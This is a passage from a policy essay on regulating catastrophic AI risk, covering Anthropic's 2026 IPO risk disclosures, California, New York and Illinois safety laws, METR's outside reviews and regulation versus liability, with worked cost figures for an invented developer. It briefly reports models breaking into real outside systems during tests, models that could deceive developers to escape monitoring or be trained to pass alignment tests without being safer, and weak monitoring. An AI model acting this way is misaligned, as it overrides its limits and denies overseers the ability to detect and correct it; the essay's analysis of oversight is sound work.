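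A 13% cut in the yearly chance of the hypothetical harm would save society about $104 million a year, at very little cost to the government. But mine injuries happen every year, so managers can watch the number fall and readers can compare companies. A developer that has never had a catastrophe would report zero before and after any improvement.

Pollution registers show how disclosure can affect a company's share price. After the Bhopal disaster, Congress made American factories report how much of each listed chemical they released, and the government published the first figures in 1989. In *Pollution as News* (1995), Hamilton found that companies on the register lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of publication. Konar and Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in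 their industries. Some of that difference may be because heavy polluters can cut emissions more easily.

Publishing figures in the register did not, however, make up for weaker liability. The plants that Akey and Appel studied released more waste once their parent companies were better protected from cleanup bills, even though anyone could look up the figures. The register also works because pollution comes in pounds, which a factory can measure and a newspaper can rank, and nobody has an equivalent unit for the danger of an AI model.

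### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, contains the most detailed account of catastrophic risk that any AI developer has given investors. American law requires a company to file a prospectus before selling shares to the public and to describe the investment's important risks in it. Investors can sue over misleading statements or omissions. However, the SEC had not vouched for the document's accuracy, as Anthropic had to state on the cover.

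The risk factors section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Anthropic warned investors about existential risk and told them that its best models had already shown abilities that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and that it expected future models to show them too. It also admitted that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them before (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Anthropic's models now do a growing share of its safety research, and Nolan reports that the company warned that misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developer did not intend) could undermine that work. The company added that it may become less able to measure how aligned its models are.

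These are serious admissions, but they are hard to use in an appraisal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic tells investors that researchers inside and outside the company have raised concerns about what advanced systems "could" do. Mowshowitz objects that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

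Anthropic was more direct about insurance. It warned that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can pay, and *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that it said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Sellers adds that the company has given uncapped indemnities, promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. After a catastrophe, the holders of those promises could compete with the public for the same money.

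Anthropic also listed its own caution as a business risk. It may delay, restrict or withhold a model if evaluations show that the model needs more testing, and it warned that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic conceded that capabilities may improve faster than it can develop and check safety measures to match. Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as using AI to speed up AI research, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

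Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War then designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, regardless of how the case ends.

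A finance department can estimate the cost of a delay, but for a catastrophe it has only a warning that one "could" happen. Investors bought the shares despite the warnings, and the price rose on the first day of trading. Nobody can observe what the price would have been without the warnings, so they may have lowered it, but they clearly didn't deter buyers.

### Risks to investors and risks to everyone else

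Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing omits AI's risks to everyone but the company's shareholders. It mentions job losses and rogue agents only as risks to Anthropic. Chakravorti, a business school dean who has compiled a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam, wants the company to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". It would cover harms to people such as a Dutch resident whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, or a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on a machine.

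Those examples fall far short of a catastrophe, and Anthropic did not cause all the harms in the register. The objection applies better to the invented company. If that company listed its shares, it would have to warn investors that they could lose $40 billion. Securities law would give it no reason to say much about the other $160 billion, which other people would lose.

The reply is that a prospectus exists to warn investors about losing money. The State of AI, a news site, made this point before the filing appeared, noting that the rules assume the worst outcome is financial. It predicted that Anthropic's lawyers would have to describe human extinction in terms that fit those rules. Chakravorti accepts that this is the document's purpose, since prospectuses grew out of the railway manias, when investors needed protection from promoters. The reply is correct, and it supports the proposal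 for a second document, because a text written for shareholders, however long, cannot do that document's job.

The effect of a second document would depend on its contents. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already has to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says those reports describe effort rather than results.

The prospectus could still help outside victims in court. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A company that has told the SEC its models could help weapon makers would struggle to argue later that such harm was unforeseeable. The warnings protect the company from shareholder claims that it hid the risks, but expose it to claims from everyone else. They would not help victims prove that a particular model caused the harm, which may be harder than proving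 it was foreseeable.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have written laws that come closer to Chakravorti's second document. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Unlike a prospectus, which describes risks to investors, the law does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as damage.

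Large developers in California must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and release a report with each new model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. State law protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

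New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold and also requires a published framework, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The state legislature had passed a tougher version in June 2025, with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes, and the final law includes neither provision.

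The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two laws but adds independent audits. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require these audits of large frontier developers, and they must take place every year from 2028.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) think California was wise to choose reporting over liability. Their evidence again comes from computer security. For two decades, companies rarely had to report any attack except a breach of personal data, so insurers had little history to work from. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers and governments would now know far more if reporting had been compulsory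 from the beginning.

The argument is persuasive for incidents that happen often. But California's definition mostly covers incidents that have killed or injured someone, or in which a catastrophe has already begun. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, if that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, could fall outside the definition. The law would then leave out many of the near misses that an analyst might use to estimate the chance of something worse. The 15 days also start only when the company discovers the incident, which gives an advantage to companies that do not look for incidents.

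The fines are also small next to what a company might gain by staying quiet. If publication raised the invented company's return probability from 40% to 60%, and it did not buy the mitigation, its owners' expected loss would grow by

(60% − 40%) × 0.4% × $40 billion = $32 million a year

A company that cared only about money would pay a $1 million fine to avoid that. But fines for several violations could add up, and a false statement to investors carries its own liability. California's suit against OpenAI shows that a company's public account of its incidents can become part of a case under other laws. A legislator who relied on the statutory fine alone would still leave companies a cheap alternative to complying.

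The revenue threshold exempts small developers from the heaviest duties. Yet these developers have the weakest reason to prevent a catastrophe, because their owners have so little to lose. Lawmakers exempted them because the most dangerous models have so far needed expensive computing and because paperwork is a heavier burden for a start-up. The exemption will become riskier if dangerous capabilities become cheaper to build.

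SB 53 turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined. But the developer writes the framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts a dispute between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin, who objected that Anthropic had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. According to Calvin, the compliance framework contains nothing binding on models used only internally, and the main policy no longer commits Anthropic to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risk is under control. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

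Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had backed SB 53 when AI regulation was politically unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, which counts in the company's favour. But a law that fines companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less, and even Anthropic, which wanted strict rules for everybody, has kept its own legal commitments loose.

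### What METR could see

Illinois's audits do not start until 2028, so evidence on outside checking comes from voluntary reviews. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, has done the most. Its reviews of Anthropic during 2026 show what an outsider can add and how much that depends on the terms of access.

Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue, threat by threat, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk from models automating research. The next report, published in August, raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the software that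 screens for chemical and biological misuse, which it had not noticed at the time.

METR published its review of the misalignment claim on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but more because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm than because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

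An analyst who read only Anthropic's conclusion might use the same low probability for each of the next ten years. If METR is right, the probability will rise as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too. A flat figure, such as the invented 0.4%, would then be too low in the later years and would lead the analyst to undervalue mitigation. The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which persuaded them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful outsider with only the published text would have been too confident in that monitoring.

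But the reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. They did not test the models or inspect the monitoring themselves, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers say Anthropic's comments did not change their conclusions, but if the company had blocked the review, readers would not have known about it.

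The terms improved within weeks. For a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR received extensive confidential data and the right to say whether the company had redacted anything important. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period before October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR used its right to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much is missing.

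In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended share filing, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones, so METR's review may not have caused the change.

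Preparing for an outside review can also reveal problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. While collecting records to share with METR, Anthropic staff discovered that the search had missed a group of transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

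A basic weakness of voluntary review is that a company can decline it or drop out, which a compulsory audit would prevent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part, but participants could drop out without the public hearing about it.

Audits do not solve the problem of measuring how safe an AI system is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. A company can train its models to do well on alignment tests without making them safer. An auditor can confirm that a company spent four more weeks on testing, but not how much that reduced the risk.

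### When a binding standard works better

A law can require the four weeks of testing without asking anyone to measure their effect. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares this kind of regulation with liability. Regulation sets rules that apply before any harm happens, such as a requirement to fit fire exits. Liability lets a company choose its own precautions and makes it pay for harm afterwards, through lawsuits.

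Companies usually know more than regulators about their own risks and the cost of reducing them, which Shavell counts in favour of liability. Liability also costs less to administer, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors must be paid every year. Regulation has the advantage where a company could not pay for the harm it might cause or would probably escape a lawsuit. Shavell thought this explained why governments regulate pollution heavily but leave many everyday accidents to the courts.

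The invented company meets both conditions that favor regulation. It could pay for only a fifth of the harm, and 60% of the time it would not bear the harm at all. The cost of inspectors is a minor objection when there are only a few large developers. An agency with a budget of $100 million a year would cost a quarter of what this one mitigation saves.

The serious difficulty with binding standards is knowing which safeguards to require, and Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators would have the same trouble with this as insurers. The technology also changes quickly. If progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a rule that takes two years to write will apply to models that have advanced by what used to be four years of progress. The developers that know the technology best would help write the rule, and they would want one they could already meet. Mowshowitz reports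 that a draft federal bill from Anthropic, which leaked in autumn 2026, would have overridden significant parts of state law.

A fixed rule also gives companies no reason to do more than it requires. It can divert effort into paperwork, as investigators found at BP's Texas City refinery, and it may push risky work abroad. Regulators can reduce some of these problems by requiring results that someone can check. For example, a regulator could hire hackers to try to steal a company's model and let the company choose its defences.

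Shavell concluded that neither regulation nor liability is best alone. A regulator who has to set one standard for companies that pose different levels of danger should set it somewhat lower than it would be without liability law, and let the threat of lawsuits push the more dangerous companies beyond it. For AI, that threat works only on developers rich enough to pay for the harm. The $400 billion company has a financial reason to go beyond a minimum for a $200 billion harm. The $40 billion company would stop at the minimum, so a rule meant for companies like it has to be close to the level of precaution needed.

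A standard also removes the competitive disadvantage of waiting, because it binds every developer at once. But it binds only developers under the law's jurisdiction, so a developer in another country could keep going.

### Disclosure and standards in the invented company

If disclosure raised the return probability to 60% and also made the manager care about all ten years, the yearly saving would be 0.6 × 0.2% × $40 billion, or $48 million. Discounted at the 15% hurdle rate, ten years of savings would be worth about $241 million. The table separates the two effects and adds the company with $400 billion at stake. The mitigation costs $400 million in every case.

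| Return probability and horizon | $40 billion at stake | $400 billion at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, four years | $91 million | $457 million |
| 60%, four years | $137 million | $685 million |
| 40%, ten years | $161 million | $803 million |
| 60%, ten years | $241 million | $1,205 million |

With both effects, the mitigation passes the company's cost-benefit test when at least about $66 billion is at stake, down from about $175 billion. The 60% figure may be too high for a harm that courts struggle to trace. The company with $40 billion at stake still rejects the project, because publication does not increase what its owners can lose.

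The company would recover its $159 million shortfall if a good audit report brought in about $32 million a year in extra profit from customers for ten years. A company whose new model earns $100 million a week might well achieve that. But customers would have to value protection for strangers and trust an audit that cannot measure how much protection the mitigation gives.

Under a binding standard, the company must carry out the mitigation before it can sell the model, so the analysts no longer need to compare $241 million with $400 million. The yearly chance of the harm falls to 0.2% whatever the owners could lose. Compliance depends on the penalty. For the manager with a four-year horizon and a 40% return probability, breaking the rule would save $309 million even after subtracting the mitigation's lost benefits, so a $1 million fine would not deter the violation. If inspectors caught half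 of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $618 million. Stopping the company from selling the model would be simpler, since each week without sales costs $100 million and a little over three weeks would cancel the gain.

Regulators could also make expensive mistakes and still do some good. If they ordered five measures at $400 million each and only one worked as well as the hypothetical mitigation, society would spend $2 billion to save $3.41 billion. Delaying useful products could erase that gain, since by the earlier estimate a four-week delay across the industry could cost society more than the mitigation saves. A legislature would do better to start with measures that don't delay releases.
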